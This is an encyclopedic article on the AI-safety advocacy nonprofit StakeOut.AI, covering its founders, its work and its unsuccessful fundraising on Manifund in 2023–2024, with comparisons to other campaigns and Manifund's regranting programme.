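# StakeOut.AI's fundraising on Manifund, 2023–2024

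## Who ran StakeOut.AI and how Manifund pays for projects

StakeOut.AI was a small nonprofit that campaigned in 2023 and early 2024 to protect the public from the harms and risks of artificial intelligence (AI), from deepfake pornography and lost jobs to the possibility that AI systems more capable than people could cause human extinction. Peter S. Park and Harry Luk founded it with a third colleague. The founders sought money for petitions, media campaigns and supporting work through Manifund, a US charity and website where projects post public funding requests. They also sought money from funders in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. EA donors were an early source of money for AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm.

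It is uncertain how much StakeOut.AI raised. The evidence suggests that it won no institutional grant and that any other funding was too little to keep it going. It dissolved in late February 2024, reportedly because no grantmaker would fund it. Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, attributed the closure to "funding pressures". He had just interviewed Park, so he was probably repeating the founders' explanation. Longterm Wiki, a third-party reference site, displays 200 of the 354 Manifund grants in its database, and none of those 200 went to StakeOut.AI, Park or Luk. This is only weak evidence that they received no Manifund money, because the site doesn't display the other 154 grants.

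### The founders and their organisation

Park was StakeOut.AI's director. His author profile on The Conversation, a news site for academics, also lists him as a postdoctoral associate in the Tegmark Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellow in AI Existential Safety. He used mathematics, social science and cognitive science to study how people and AI systems affect each other, including whether humans would regret handing their decisions to highly autonomous systems. Luk had a background in online marketing and wrote the group's posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Haimes mentions the third co-founder but doesn't name them.

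The founders began work around the start of September 2023, judging by a question Luk posted to the EA Forum, *Fiscal sponsorship, ops support, or incubation?*. In it, he described the pair as about a month into founding an AI safety nonprofit. The forum's topic listing, *Fiscal sponsorship*, dates the post to 4 October 2023. By then the two had finished a founders' agreement and a funding proposal. The date of formal incorporation, if any, is unknown.

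They later announced the launch on the same forum. The exact date is uncertain, but the founders listed research presented at the first international AI Safety Summit among the group's achievements. The UK hosted that summit at the start of November 2023, so the announcement came after it and presumably before the organisation closed in late February 2024. The founders had hoped to introduce the project earlier in the autumn, and they explained that they had put projects ahead of fundraising in their first months. Their appeal to forum readers therefore had less than four months to bring in donations.

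StakeOut.AI's legal form is also unclear. In October 2023 Luk and Park had no legal entity and were weighing three ways to get one or do without:

- A fiscal sponsor, meaning an existing charity that takes in donations and handles the paperwork for a project that has no charitable status of its own. Luk and Park had mostly been looking at this option.
- A paid operations service, which could register a new entity within a couple of weeks and would leave the founders free of a parent body's policies and reputation.
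- An incubator, which was likely to be the cheapest and would bring contact with other founders, but would tie them to the timetable of a cohort.

Luk also asked whether they needed a legal entity before they could start fundraising. The founders later called StakeOut.AI a nonprofit, but it is not known whether they registered it, obtained tax-exempt status or found a sponsor. US donors can claim a tax deduction only for gifts to qualifying charities.

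Nothing suggests that anyone has revived the organisation since. The Conversation's profile of Park describes the directorship in the present tense, but it is undated, and such profiles are often out of date. Haimes reported that the founders had moved on to other roles. As of 2026, StakeOut.AI appears to be defunct.

### From a project page to a payment

Donors' money on Manifund goes first to Manifold for Charity, the registered charity behind the website, which then pays the project. Manifund described the procedure in 2023, when it launched a programme for paying out other people's donations. Someone who wants funding posts a proposal on the site, where anyone can read and comment on it. Donors decide whether to back it. Manifund's staff then check that the grant is legitimate, legal and in line with the charity's mission. Once they approve it, the money goes to the recipient's account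 on the site, and the recipient withdraws it. Recipients could be individuals or companies as well as nonprofits, so for Manifund's purposes the answer to Luk's second question was no.

Almost all of this was public. Manifund published the recipient's name, the project description and the size of each grant, and it advised people with sensitive proposals to apply elsewhere, for example to the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the EA funds (grant funds run from within the movement). This openness let strangers find and fund a new organisation's proposal, but it also let them see if the proposal attracted little money.

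A project on Manifund has a funding goal, which is the full sum the applicant asks for, and a minimum funding level, below which Manifund returns the pledges to donors. Krueger's *Evitable*, a project page from the end of 2025, asked for $1.5 million for a new nonprofit that would organise the public against the race to build superintelligence, and set the minimum at $1,000. With a month left, three people had pledged a total of $5,182. This cleared the minimum, so the project could collect the money once Krueger had signed a grant agreement and Manifund had approved the grant. A low minimum makes an applicant less likely to end up with nothing, but if a plan needs the whole sum to work, a high minimum keeps donors from paying for only part of it.

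Manifund described public proposals, staff screening, approval and withdrawal in 2023, so those terms applied when StakeOut.AI was raising money. The evidence is weaker that projects had a funding minimum and that pledges were returned if they missed it. Manifund compared its system to Kickstarter, where backers pay only if a project reaches its target, and in summer 2023 it redesigned its listings to show how much more money each project could take. Conditional pledges were probably in force by the winter of 2023–24, though the clear statement of the rule dates from two years later. The evidence for a signed contract is also from later. Under Manifund's *Grant Agreement* for a project starting in March 2026, recipients must accept the terms before they receive any money and may spend it only on the stated purpose unless the charity agrees to a change in advance. Manifund may well have used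 a similar contract in 2023, but that is a guess.

### Regrantors, small donors and the money available in 2023

Small donors and regrantors can fund Manifund projects. Small donors pledge their own money and don't have to explain why. A regrantor receives a budget from a donor and chooses which projects to fund with it. Manifund asks regrantors to explain each grant in writing.

The regranting model came from the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which gave away roughly $100 million in six months before FTX collapsed in late 2022. Manifund planned to allocate about $2 million over six months, $1.5 million of it from a single anonymous donor. It started with 14 regrantors, whose budgets ranged from $50,000 to $400,000, and expected to be most useful to people and organisations looking for between $1,000 and $200,000.

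A single regrantor could provide most of a project's funding. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, raised $190,000 through Manifund in 2023 from six donors and two regrantors, one of whom, Tristan Hume, awarded $150,000 of the total. Even a regrantor with the smallest budget could pay for a modest project alone. Gavriel Kleinwaks, who had $50,000 to award, gave $41,700 to one biosecurity proposal.

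In its review of the year, Manifund reported sending $2.06 million to projects, nearly all of it as grants. About forty donors who were not regrantors gave $95,000 of the grant money, just under 5 per cent. They gave about $2,400 each on average, but the two largest individual donors gave $25,000 and $20,000.

Funding was just as uneven by subject. Technical AI safety, meaning research on the systems themselves, received $1.57 million across 27 projects, or about $58,000 per project. AI governance, the category closest to StakeOut.AI's work, received $112,000 across ten projects, or about $11,000 each. Some projects count in both categories. An advocacy group that hoped to pay several salaries from Manifund alone would have needed to raise far more than the typical governance project.

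Getting a regrantor's attention was hard too. Applicants posted 150 projects in Manifund's open call during 2023, but Manifund thought regrantors generally preferred to spend their budgets on projects they had started themselves. The regrantors with the largest budgets were busy and made few grants, and for most of the year it looked as if much of their money would go unspent. In the last weeks of December, they recommended so many grants that the budget ran out, and Manifund had to refuse two it would otherwise have approved.

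StakeOut.AI was making its case to the public at roughly this time. The anonymous donor was open to renewing the programme for 2024 but had not committed to it. Some projects still received money. *Regranting in 2026*, a later look back at the programme, includes a $190,000 grant from January 2024 for a test of how much AI models know about weapons of mass destruction. That was a technical project that already had the backing of a regrantor, Dan Hendrycks. A new campaign group without such backing was probably applying at a bad time, whatever the merits of its plans.

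### Why a charity has to be careful with political advocacy

StakeOut.AI also wanted to change the law, and a US charity cannot fund that kind of work as freely as it funds research. Manifold for Charity is tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so donors can deduct their gifts. In return, the law bars such charities from supporting or opposing candidates for office and allows them to lobby only as a limited part of their work. Lobbying includes urging the public to press legislators over a particular bill, which tax lawyers call grassroots lobbying. Teaching people about a risk and commenting to a government agency on its rules do not normally count. Groups that want to lobby heavily often set up a second body under section 501(c)(4), which can lobby much more freely but cannot offer donors the deduction. Krueger planned to do this for Evitable and promised to keep its grassroots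 lobbying limited in the meantime.

Manifund faced this problem in its first summer of regranting, when Holly Elmore, who had left the research organisation Rethink Priorities to become an advocate, asked for money to organise people in the United States in favour of a moratorium on the most advanced AI. In a July 2023 comment, Elmore (2023) worried that the political side of the plan put it outside what Manifund could support, and she raised the question with the staff. Manifund said publicly that it was still working out to what extent a 501(c)(3) could fund such a project, and Elmore opened a separate GoFundMe appeal for individual donors. Her Manifund proposal said that none of its money would go directly to lobbying or political campaigns.

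Austin Chen, who ran Manifund with Rachel Weinberg, said he had given half of his own $50,000 regrantor budget to four projects, including Elmore's. Longterm Wiki puts the total she received at $5,300. Manifund later handled much larger sums for similar work, including $100,000 for PauseAI US, which organises public support for a pause in AI development.

The precautions mostly involved paperwork. In undated working notes titled *Legal notes international payments fiscal sponsorship*, the team behind Manifold Markets reasoned that approving a charitable project also required a written explanation of why it qualified. Recipients abroad would also have to account for their spending, and the charity would have to stop paying them if they spent the money on something the tax authorities would not accept.

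Much of StakeOut.AI's work, such as informing the public and answering government consultations, would have been easy to defend under these rules. Its plan to gather signatures and deliver them to lawmakers would have been harder to defend, especially if the petitions named a particular bill. Manifund might have asked for the kind of assurance Elmore gave. But since Manifund later funded her and PauseAI US, the law alone probably doesn't explain why StakeOut.AI ran out of money.

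## What StakeOut.AI did and the strategy it defended

When the founders announced StakeOut.AI on the EA Forum, they listed five achievements: research for a scorecard of AI governance proposals, a webinar for Hollywood actors, submissions to US government agencies, work on open letters and petitions, and media interviews. Outside records support parts of this list, but they usually show less than the founders described. The founders' own account is the only source for the webinar.

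### The governance scorecard

The scorecard is the best documented of the five. It makes up the first half of *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy*, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released on 30 October 2023, two days before the UK's AI Safety Summit opened. FLI is a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. That March, it had joined thousands of researchers and executives in calling for a pause of at least six months on the largest AI experiments.

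FLI compared 17 proposals on 12 yes-or-no questions. One was whether a proposal contained any specific safety measures, even voluntary ones. Six were whether developers would be required to register their systems, submit to outside audits, show that a system was safe before training and deploying it, keep risks below a numerical limit, accept liability for harm, and stay under a cap on computing power. Three were whether the proposal avoided exempting open-source models, large language models (the kind behind chatbots) and military systems. The last two were whether it called for an international regulator and whether it avoided calling for AI to replace humanity.

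FLI published no totals, but adding up the ticks gives this ranking:

| Ticks out of 12 | Proposals |
|---|---|
| 12 | Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Shut it All Down" |
| 11 | FLI's own Safety Standards Policy; PauseAI's proposal; the Treaty on AI Safety and Collaboration |
| 10 | Ditchley Declaration |
| 9 | GovAI's international AI organisation; "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" |
| 8 | EU AI Act compromise; AI Treaty open letter |
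| 7 | Chinese AI policy |
| 6 | President Biden's executive order; French revision of the EU AI Act |
| 5 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy; UK government's safety processes |
| 4 | Partnership on AI's deployment guidance |
| 1 | Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" |
| 0 | Rich Sutton's "AI Succession" |

Fifteen of the 17 contained some specific safety measure. Only four set numerical limits on risk, and only four capped computing power. FLI thought the most important difference was between binding rules and voluntary ones, because companies under competitive pressure would probably not stick to voluntary guidelines. Its main example was the AI company Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which let development continue as long as the company considered it safe.

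FLI's alternative also had four safety levels, but it called for an immediate pause on any system that failed to meet its standards. The third level covered systems whose training used 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and systems that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse. A national authority would have to approve the developer's safety plan before training began. At the fourth level, for systems that might make human-level AI possible, an international agency would have to certify a formal proof of safety before release.

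The totals are a poor guide to which proposal was best. They weight every question equally, and FLI both chose the questions and graded its own policy. It is also much easier to satisfy all twelve criteria in a magazine essay, like Yudkowsky's, than in a government order, like Biden's.

At the end of the document, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) thanked "Dr. Peter Park from MIT" for the research underlying the scorecard but did not mention StakeOut.AI. Park worked in Tegmark's laboratory at MIT and also directed StakeOut.AI, so there is good evidence that he did the research but none about which job he did it for. *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023) confirms that FLI produced the scorecard shortly before the meeting, but not that Tegmark presented it there. The founders' account that he did is plausible, since he co-founded FLI.

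### The webinar, the government submissions and the petitions

The webinar was meant to warn Hollywood actors about the threat that advanced AI posed to their jobs and safety. The founders gave no date, audience size or partner organisation, and no independent account of the event seems to exist.

They said they had made submissions to several US agencies and named three. The one to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, is certain because NIST lists a comment from StakeOut.AI, dated 31 January 2024, among more than 240 responses to a request for information. The list also includes OpenAI, Google and dozens of private individuals. Biden's executive order had given the agency several AI assignments, and NIST (2023) asked for advice on carrying them out. One assignment was a report on standards for synthetic content, including sexual images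 of real adults made without their consent. This was close to StakeOut.AI's concern with deepfake pornography, but respondents could choose their topics, and it is not known which ones the group addressed.

If the submission in the NIST entry is the one the founders meant, they announced StakeOut.AI no earlier than 31 January 2024. That would have left them at most about four weeks to win over the forum's readers before the organisation closed.

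The other two submissions are harder to trace. The one to the U.S. Copyright Office was probably a response to *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023), an inquiry that opened in August and covered the use of copyrighted works to train AI. No comment under StakeOut.AI's name has been found there, although the founders may have submitted one under their own names. They did not say which White House Office of Management and Budget consultation they had answered.

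The founders also said they had worked to circulate several open letters, petitions and reports, which they did not name and may not have written. At least one petition, *Right AI Laws, to Right Our Future* on Change.org, was StakeOut.AI's own. It asked people to unite behind AI regulation. The number of signatures is unknown. The founders reported that members of the public had signed, but they also asked forum readers to help "kickstart" the petitions, so the petitions probably didn't have many signatures yet.

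### The *New York Times* quotation

The founders mentioned media interviews around the world but named only one outlet, the *New York Times*. Its columnist Kevin Roose described effective accelerationism (e/acc), a loose movement whose supporters want AI to develop as fast as possible and without guardrails, in a column that the Indian newspaper *DT Next* reprinted as *The Automation Race*. Roose identified Park as the director of StakeOut.AI and quoted him calling e/acc "a dangerous unaccountable ideology inspired by replacing humanity with AI". The column ran in the paper of 10 December 2023, according to *Kevin Roose explains Effective Accelerationism (e/acc) in AI*, a post published that day on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

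The quotation is real, and it gave a group about three months old a mention in a leading newspaper, but the founders described it inaccurately. They said they had used the newspaper to criticise some industry leaders for thinking that "humanity should roll over and let the robots overtake us", putting those words in quotation marks. No industry leader says this in the column. Roose wrote nearly the same words to describe the idea that e/acc's critics object to. StakeOut.AI repeated the line in its Change.org petition, with the same attribution.

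StakeOut.AI's founders had some grounds for the charge. As Roose reported, Andreessen, a prominent technology investor, supported e/acc, and that movement's founders had written of creating "unthinkable next-generation lifeforms". But on the scorecard that drew on Park's own research, Andreessen's manifesto passed the test of not calling for human replacement, and only Sutton, an AI researcher, failed it. StakeOut.AI could have made its point just as well by quoting Sutton accurately. The slip matters more than usual because StakeOut.AI's founders had promised to be careful not to misrepresent things and had told potential donors that truthfulness was their advantage over a richer industry.

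### From victims' stories to laws

StakeOut.AI wanted to get AI laws passed before anyone built AI more capable than humans. Its strategy was to tell the stories of people whom AI had harmed or might harm. The founders gave three examples: women and girls whose likenesses appear in deepfake pornography, artists whose work AI companies had used to train their replacements, and parents who feared that AI would take their children's jobs and perhaps replace the human species. The founders planned to bring these stories to journalists, officials and above all the public, collect petition signatures from people who were moved by them, and deliver the signatures to lawmakers.

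This is grassroots mobilization, or seeking policy change by organising the general public. AI safety groups had mostly relied on elite mobilization, which involves persuading officials, experts and company leaders directly. The founders thought the public campaign could strengthen that work and did not propose to replace it. They promised to stay open to advice from people who worked with policymakers, so that the laws the campaign demanded would be feasible.

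StakeOut.AI campaigned under the slogan "the right AI laws" but had not settled which laws those were. Its team said they would work this out as well as they could. They also doubted that responsible scaling policies, the kind of company commitment that did poorly on the scorecard, were a good idea. The lack of specific laws was a weakness in the campaign, because people who signed could agree that AI needed regulation without agreeing on any particular rule.

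### Park and Tegmark's argument for a united front

The strategy also depended on getting people with very different complaints to campaign together. Park and Tegmark (2023) argued for this in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*. They thought resistance to AI was weak largely because people who had already lost work to it were fighting alone, while those who would lose work later waited to see what happened.

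They made the argument with a mathematical model of a conflict between a "pro-human movement", split into *m* parts, and an "AI replacement movement", split into *n* parts. The two sides fight a series of battles along a line, and each battle moves the front one step. The pro-human side loses the whole conflict if the front moves *m* steps into its territory and wins if it pushes the front *n* steps the other way. The chance of winning a battle depends on the average strength of each side's parts, so a divided movement fights every battle at a disadvantage. If the AI side has *s* times the total strength of its opponents, and *x* stands for *sm/n*, then in the simplest version the pro-human side's chance of winning overall is

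(1 − *x*ᵐ) / (1 − *x*ᵐ⁺ⁿ)

or *m*/(*m* + *n*) when *x* is exactly 1.

If the AI side is five times as strong and has ten parts, a united opposition has about a 50 per cent chance of winning. That chance falls to 17 per cent if the opposition splits in two, and to about 1 per cent if it splits in three. But this depends on the AI side being much stronger. If it is only twice as strong, two groups do slightly better than one, with an 84 per cent chance of winning compared with 80 per cent. Park and Tegmark proved that complete unity is best when the AI side is strong enough. For the rest of the paper they assumed that it is, because AI developers have a lot of money and their systems keep improving.

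The second half of the model is about whether people will join. Uniting costs each member something now and pays off later, and only if the movement wins. A self-interested member will therefore refuse if the cost outweighs the expected benefit. Park and Tegmark identified five attitudes that lead to refusal:

- Myopia: caring too little about the future.
- Naivety: underestimating the harm that defeat would bring, compared with the cost of helping now.
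- Collaborationism: expecting to gain from the other side's victory.
- Defeatism: thinking the other side is too strong to beat.
- Complacency: thinking it is too weak to worry about.

StakeOut.AI's plan fits this analysis well. An artist's story might convince an office worker that it could happen to them too, and a growing petition might persuade people that they could win. Hollywood was a natural place to start. Park and Tegmark noted that the Writers Guild of America had won protections against AI after a 146-day strike, and they credited its success partly to members who acted early.

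But the model does not show that such a campaign would work. It contains no evidence about whether victims' stories change anyone's mind. The AI side's strength is also a fixed number, so a public campaign in the model can't provoke a stronger reaction from industry or turn officials against regulation.

The founders cited the paper for a narrower point: rich industries run sophisticated influence campaigns and sometimes create front groups, which look independent but serve the industry. Park and Tegmark gave examples from packaging and plastics. Packaging companies and their associates, including Coca-Cola, created the anti-litter charity Keep America Beautiful, which encouraged the public to blame litter on individuals rather than the makers of throwaway packaging. Plastics companies set up the Council for Solid Waste Solutions to promote recycling, although scientists had warned executives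 in 1973 that recycling would be costly and that sorting the material was not feasible. These cases make it reasonable to watch for similar tactics in AI, but they aren't evidence that AI companies had used them. Park and Tegmark also collected remarks by AI leaders that could discourage opposition, but acknowledged that the remarks alone did not prove any intent to divide opponents.

### Objections on the forum

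The launch announcement drew six comments, one of them an automated summary and another since deleted. The most critical commenter had no confidence in the founders' ability to carry out this strategy and thought they showed little understanding of its trade-offs. The commenter said that rallying the public might make sense, but that it could also do a lot of harm and be counterproductive in many ways. The commenter also accused the founders of posturing and invited anyone who disagreed to respond, but none of the surviving comments does so.

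The charge of posturing is easy to understand. The founders had written that their movement was not for people who didn't mind "being enslaved by robot overlords" or who missed the days when only intellectual elites discussed AI safety, and they asked anyone with such views to stop reading. This was a poor way to win over the readers they were asking for help, some of whom had spent years on elite mobilization.

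The warning that the campaign could backfire is harder to assess, because the commenter didn't say how it might happen. The founders had named several dangers themselves. A campaign might polarise opinion within or between countries, worsen an AI arms race, or strengthen the accelerationists. Large companies might shape the new laws to keep out smaller rivals, and demands for action might come before policy experts had workable proposals. So the founders had thought about trade-offs more than the commenter acknowledged. But the commenter was right to find their safeguards inadequate. Most were promises to monitor a danger or think about it, and the founders didn't say what they would do if, for example, AI regulation became a partisan issue.

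The founders also apologised for offering no probability of success and no cost-effectiveness analysis, which EA readers would expect from a new project. They explained that success wasn't guaranteed, because the public might not create enough pressure and companies might break any resulting laws. This doesn't justify leaving out an estimate, since probabilities are for outcomes that aren't guaranteed. A rough figure would have been easy to criticise, but it would have given donors some way to compare StakeOut.AI with other projects.

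Another commenter broadly agreed with the founders but asked about their opposition to replacing humans, and whether it might be good if control of the future passed mostly peacefully to AI systems and digital humans over the century. Luk answered that his beliefs were rooted in Christianity and that he had not considered digital humans. He said the aim for now was to protect biological humans, and beyond that he didn't know. His candid answer probably did little to persuade the people in EA who take the question seriously.

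The founders thought a deeper obstacle was that grassroots work on AI safety had arguably been taboo in EA for several years. They said they had spoken individually with more than 100 people in the movement and that many supported them in private. They reported that some feared open support would damage their careers, and that another nonprofit's co-founder had advised them not to thank anyone by name without permission. Readers can't check any of this because the founders kept their supporters anonymous. People are often more encouraging in private conversation than with their own money, so private praise followed by public silence doesn't prove that anyone was afraid. The founders may have been right that grassroots work carried a stigma, but Austin Chen of Manifund had still openly funded Elmore's campaign.

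## What StakeOut.AI asked for and what it received

No donor is known to have publicly put their name to support for StakeOut.AI, as Austin Chen did for Elmore. The amount the founders asked for, the budget they proposed and the amount they received are also unknown. The clearest statement about the outcome comes from Haimes, who wrote in Into AI Safety's *Podcast interview series featuring Dr. Peter Park* that StakeOut.AI had to dissolve "because no granter would fund them".

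### The founders' appeals

Luk and Park had a finished funding proposal by early October 2023, while they were still looking for a fiscal sponsor. Nobody has published it, and it isn't known who received it.

Haimes's wording implies that the founders approached more than one grantmaker, but he gave no names, dates or sums. The first interview, Into AI Safety's *StakeOut.AI w/ Dr. Peter Park (1)* (2024), came out on 4 March, soon after the closure. It has chapters on the scorecard, the Hollywood webinar and the open letters, but none on fundraising.

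The Long-Term Future Fund and the other EA funds were obvious places to apply, but neither the founders nor the funds are known to have confirmed an application. The funds' lists of grants can't settle the matter, because they leave out both refused applicants and groups that never applied. Haimes's statement could also be true if StakeOut.AI ran out of money while waiting for an answer, rather than after a series of rejections. His statement covers only grantmakers, so some individuals may have given small amounts.

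The launch announcement on the EA Forum is the only appeal whose wording survives. The founders asked for donations at the very end, in the same sentence where they asked readers to help with the petitions and put them in touch with people harmed by AI. They gave no target, budget or deadline, and didn't say what donations would pay for or that the organisation might have to close without them. StakeOut.AI probably had only a few weeks left by then, but readers had no way of knowing that the need was urgent.

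Donors could also judge only the five public achievements. The founders said they were coordinating allies' media campaigns behind the scenes and had to keep the details secret to protect those allies, their sources and the victims they were helping. That may have been a good reason, but the secrecy made StakeOut.AI an awkward fit for a site as open as Manifund.

The founders' request on Manifund is the hardest of their appeals to trace. No project page under the name of StakeOut.AI, Luk or Park has turned up, so the date, funding goal, minimum funding, pledges and any comments from regrantors or staff are unknown. If the request missed its minimum, that would explain why the visible part of Longterm Wiki's database shows no grant. It would not so easily explain the missing page, because Manifund has kept at least some failed requests online. A proposal from Ekō, an international campaign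 group, is still up, labelled "Not funded", and Manifund's *Global catastrophic risks*, a listing from early 2026, has a separate section for projects that raised nothing. The founders may have used a different title or taken the page down.

### Other campaigns on the same site

Elmore's appeal in the summer of 2023, which raised $5,300, is the closest in time. Chen had publicly praised her work, and people on the EA Forum argued about the praise. Elmore thanked him for his confidence and thought he had done nothing wrong. But one potential donor said that promotional descriptions made them less likely to fund a project, because they might not have time to work out how much was hype. StakeOut.AI's announcement, which included slogans and a list of people the movement was not for, would probably have put off the same donor.

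PauseAI US received $100,000 on Manifund, much more than StakeOut.AI, although it called for measures at least as drastic. So a grassroots strategy did not rule out a large sum, at least for a campaign that was better known by the time it sought funding.

Krueger's Evitable shows how little a new campaign might raise on Manifund, even with an experienced AI researcher in charge. By early February 2026 it had raised about $5,280 of its $1.5 million goal, or roughly a third of one per cent. Even so, only two of a dozen open proposals in the same listing had raised more, and seven had no pledges. Those seven included a pitch seeking $40,000 for a short documentary and music video about an AI apocalypse, and a British project seeking $300,000 to spot polarising stories early.

 

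Nearly all of Evitable's money came from one regrantor, Ryan Kidd. Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, a record of the regranting programme, lists a $5,000 grant from him in February 2026. The rest came to a few hundred dollars, including $127 from JJ Hepburn. Kidd made 38 grants in that funding cycle, with a median of $5,000 and a maximum of $20,000, so the size of the grant was no sign that he doubted the campaign. In the same month he gave $5,000 to Forethought, a research group that studies how to manage the arrival of superintelligent AI. Four other regrantors gave Forethought a further $360,000, and none of them funded Evitable.

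But Krueger wasn't relying on Manifund. On Evitable's Manifund page, he said the organisation was self-funded so far, with $40,000 tentatively committed by private donors. He also expected money from some combination of FLI, the Long-Term Future Fund, private donors and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of AI safety work. An organisation's total on Manifund can therefore be a small part of its income. If StakeOut.AI raised little or nothing there, that alone would not necessarily have closed it, but it had no other known income.

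StakeOut.AI had an unusually close link to FLI, one of the funders on Krueger's list, through Park's work with FLI co-founder Tegmark. It is unknown whether StakeOut.AI asked FLI for a grant. The connection might have helped, or FLI might have seen a conflict of interest in funding Tegmark's colleague.

Krueger also gave donors more concrete answers about how the campaign might go wrong. Evitable would have people attack its messages before release to prepare for hostile responses, and would write plans for handling a media crisis, whereas StakeOut.AI's founders had mostly promised to watch for such dangers. But Evitable had not raised much money on Manifund by February 2026, so it is hard to argue that a more careful proposal would have rescued StakeOut.AI's fundraising there.

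Ekō's unfunded proposal is perhaps the closest to StakeOut.AI's in strategy. The group wanted to mobilise consumers, shareholders and workers against risky behaviour by AI companies, and to build a public account of AI harms that would create the conditions for regulation. Its failure suggests that campaigning experience was not enough to persuade Manifund's donors, although the "Not funded" label does not include a reason.

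### Was the grassroots strategy the problem?

StakeOut.AI's founders believed that grassroots work carried a stigma among EA donors. The regranting record offers some support for a narrower version of this. Regrantors in the 2025–26 cycle paid for many projects that explained AI to the public, but for very few that tried to organise or persuade people politically. These are the grants that come closest to StakeOut.AI's work:

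| Project | Total from regrantors | Number of regrantors |
|---|---|---|
| Feature film about people gradually losing power to AI | $100,000 | 2 |
| AI Digest, interactive explainers and demonstrations | $97,000 | 4 |
| Asterisk AI Blogging Fellowship | $70,000 | 2 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $28,000 | 3 |
| AI safety TikTok channel | $11,000 | 3 |
| *Making God*, a documentary on AI risks | $10,000 | 2 |
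| *Out of This Box*, an AI safety musical | $10,000 | 2 |
| Persuasion campaign for a US–China AI treaty | $10,000 | 1 |
| Evitable | $5,000 | 1 |
| Videos on AI news and the threat of extinction | $2,000 | 1 |

The treaty campaign and Evitable together received $15,000, and the other eight projects received $328,000. StakeOut.AI did both kinds of work, so a request limited to its webinars and media work might have had a better chance than one for petitions. But the record omits proposals that regrantors turned down, so the gap could exist because few campaigners applied, not because regrantors were prejudiced against them. The grants also came at least a year after StakeOut.AI closed, and regrantors' preferences may have changed by then.

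The Center for AI Policy's experience is a reason to doubt that the grassroots strategy was the whole problem. The center tried to persuade Congress directly to pass AI safety laws, which is elite mobilization, yet in 2025 it too reported that it had failed to win money from traditional donors. Perhaps those donors were wary of any advocacy for strict AI laws. They may equally have objected to each organisation for reasons unrelated to strategy.

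### How regrantors explained their choices

No regrantor's opinion of StakeOut.AI is on record, but regrantors' comments on other projects give some idea of what the founders would have needed. Many regrantors relied on people they already trusted. Thomas Larsen backed a project on unusual forms of cooperation between AI systems after asking several trusted contacts about the team and hearing only praise. Joel Becker, who gave $150,000 to the Australian research group Lyptus, said colleagues had heavily influenced his view of it. Neel Nanda asked Forethought to apply, then gave it $200,000.

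Other funders cited the applicants' past work. Gavin Leech provided $97,000 of the film's budget, saying that its makers were experienced filmmakers whose AI art he admired. He could also confirm their claim that their methods cost less than a tenth as much as traditional production. Richard Ngo gave $100,000 to Apart, which trains AI safety researchers, partly because he thought it had run its programme very well.

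StakeOut.AI was only a few months old, and its best evidence of competence was the scorecard, which FLI had published with credit to Park alone. The founders said they had supporters in EA but wouldn't name them in public. Those supporters could have vouched for the group privately, but they may not have wanted to if they were as worried about their careers as the founders believed.

Refusals from other funders could also have counted against it. When Nanda gave $60,000 to the Asterisk blogging fellowship, he noted that the existing funders had simply missed it, so there was no "adverse selection", the risk that a project still looking for money may be one that better-informed funders have already examined and rejected. A regrantor who knew that several grantmakers had turned StakeOut.AI down might have worried about this. Not every regrantor would have. Larsen gave $10,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure,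 which runs the forum LessWrong, partly because it couldn't get money from many of the usual sources, but Larsen already believed that Lightcone had achieved a great deal.

Even a successful request might not have kept StakeOut.AI open for long. Manifund reports that 22 regrantors across the programme have given $5.1 million to 201 projects, an average of about $25,000 per project, which would not have paid one founder an ordinary American salary for a year.
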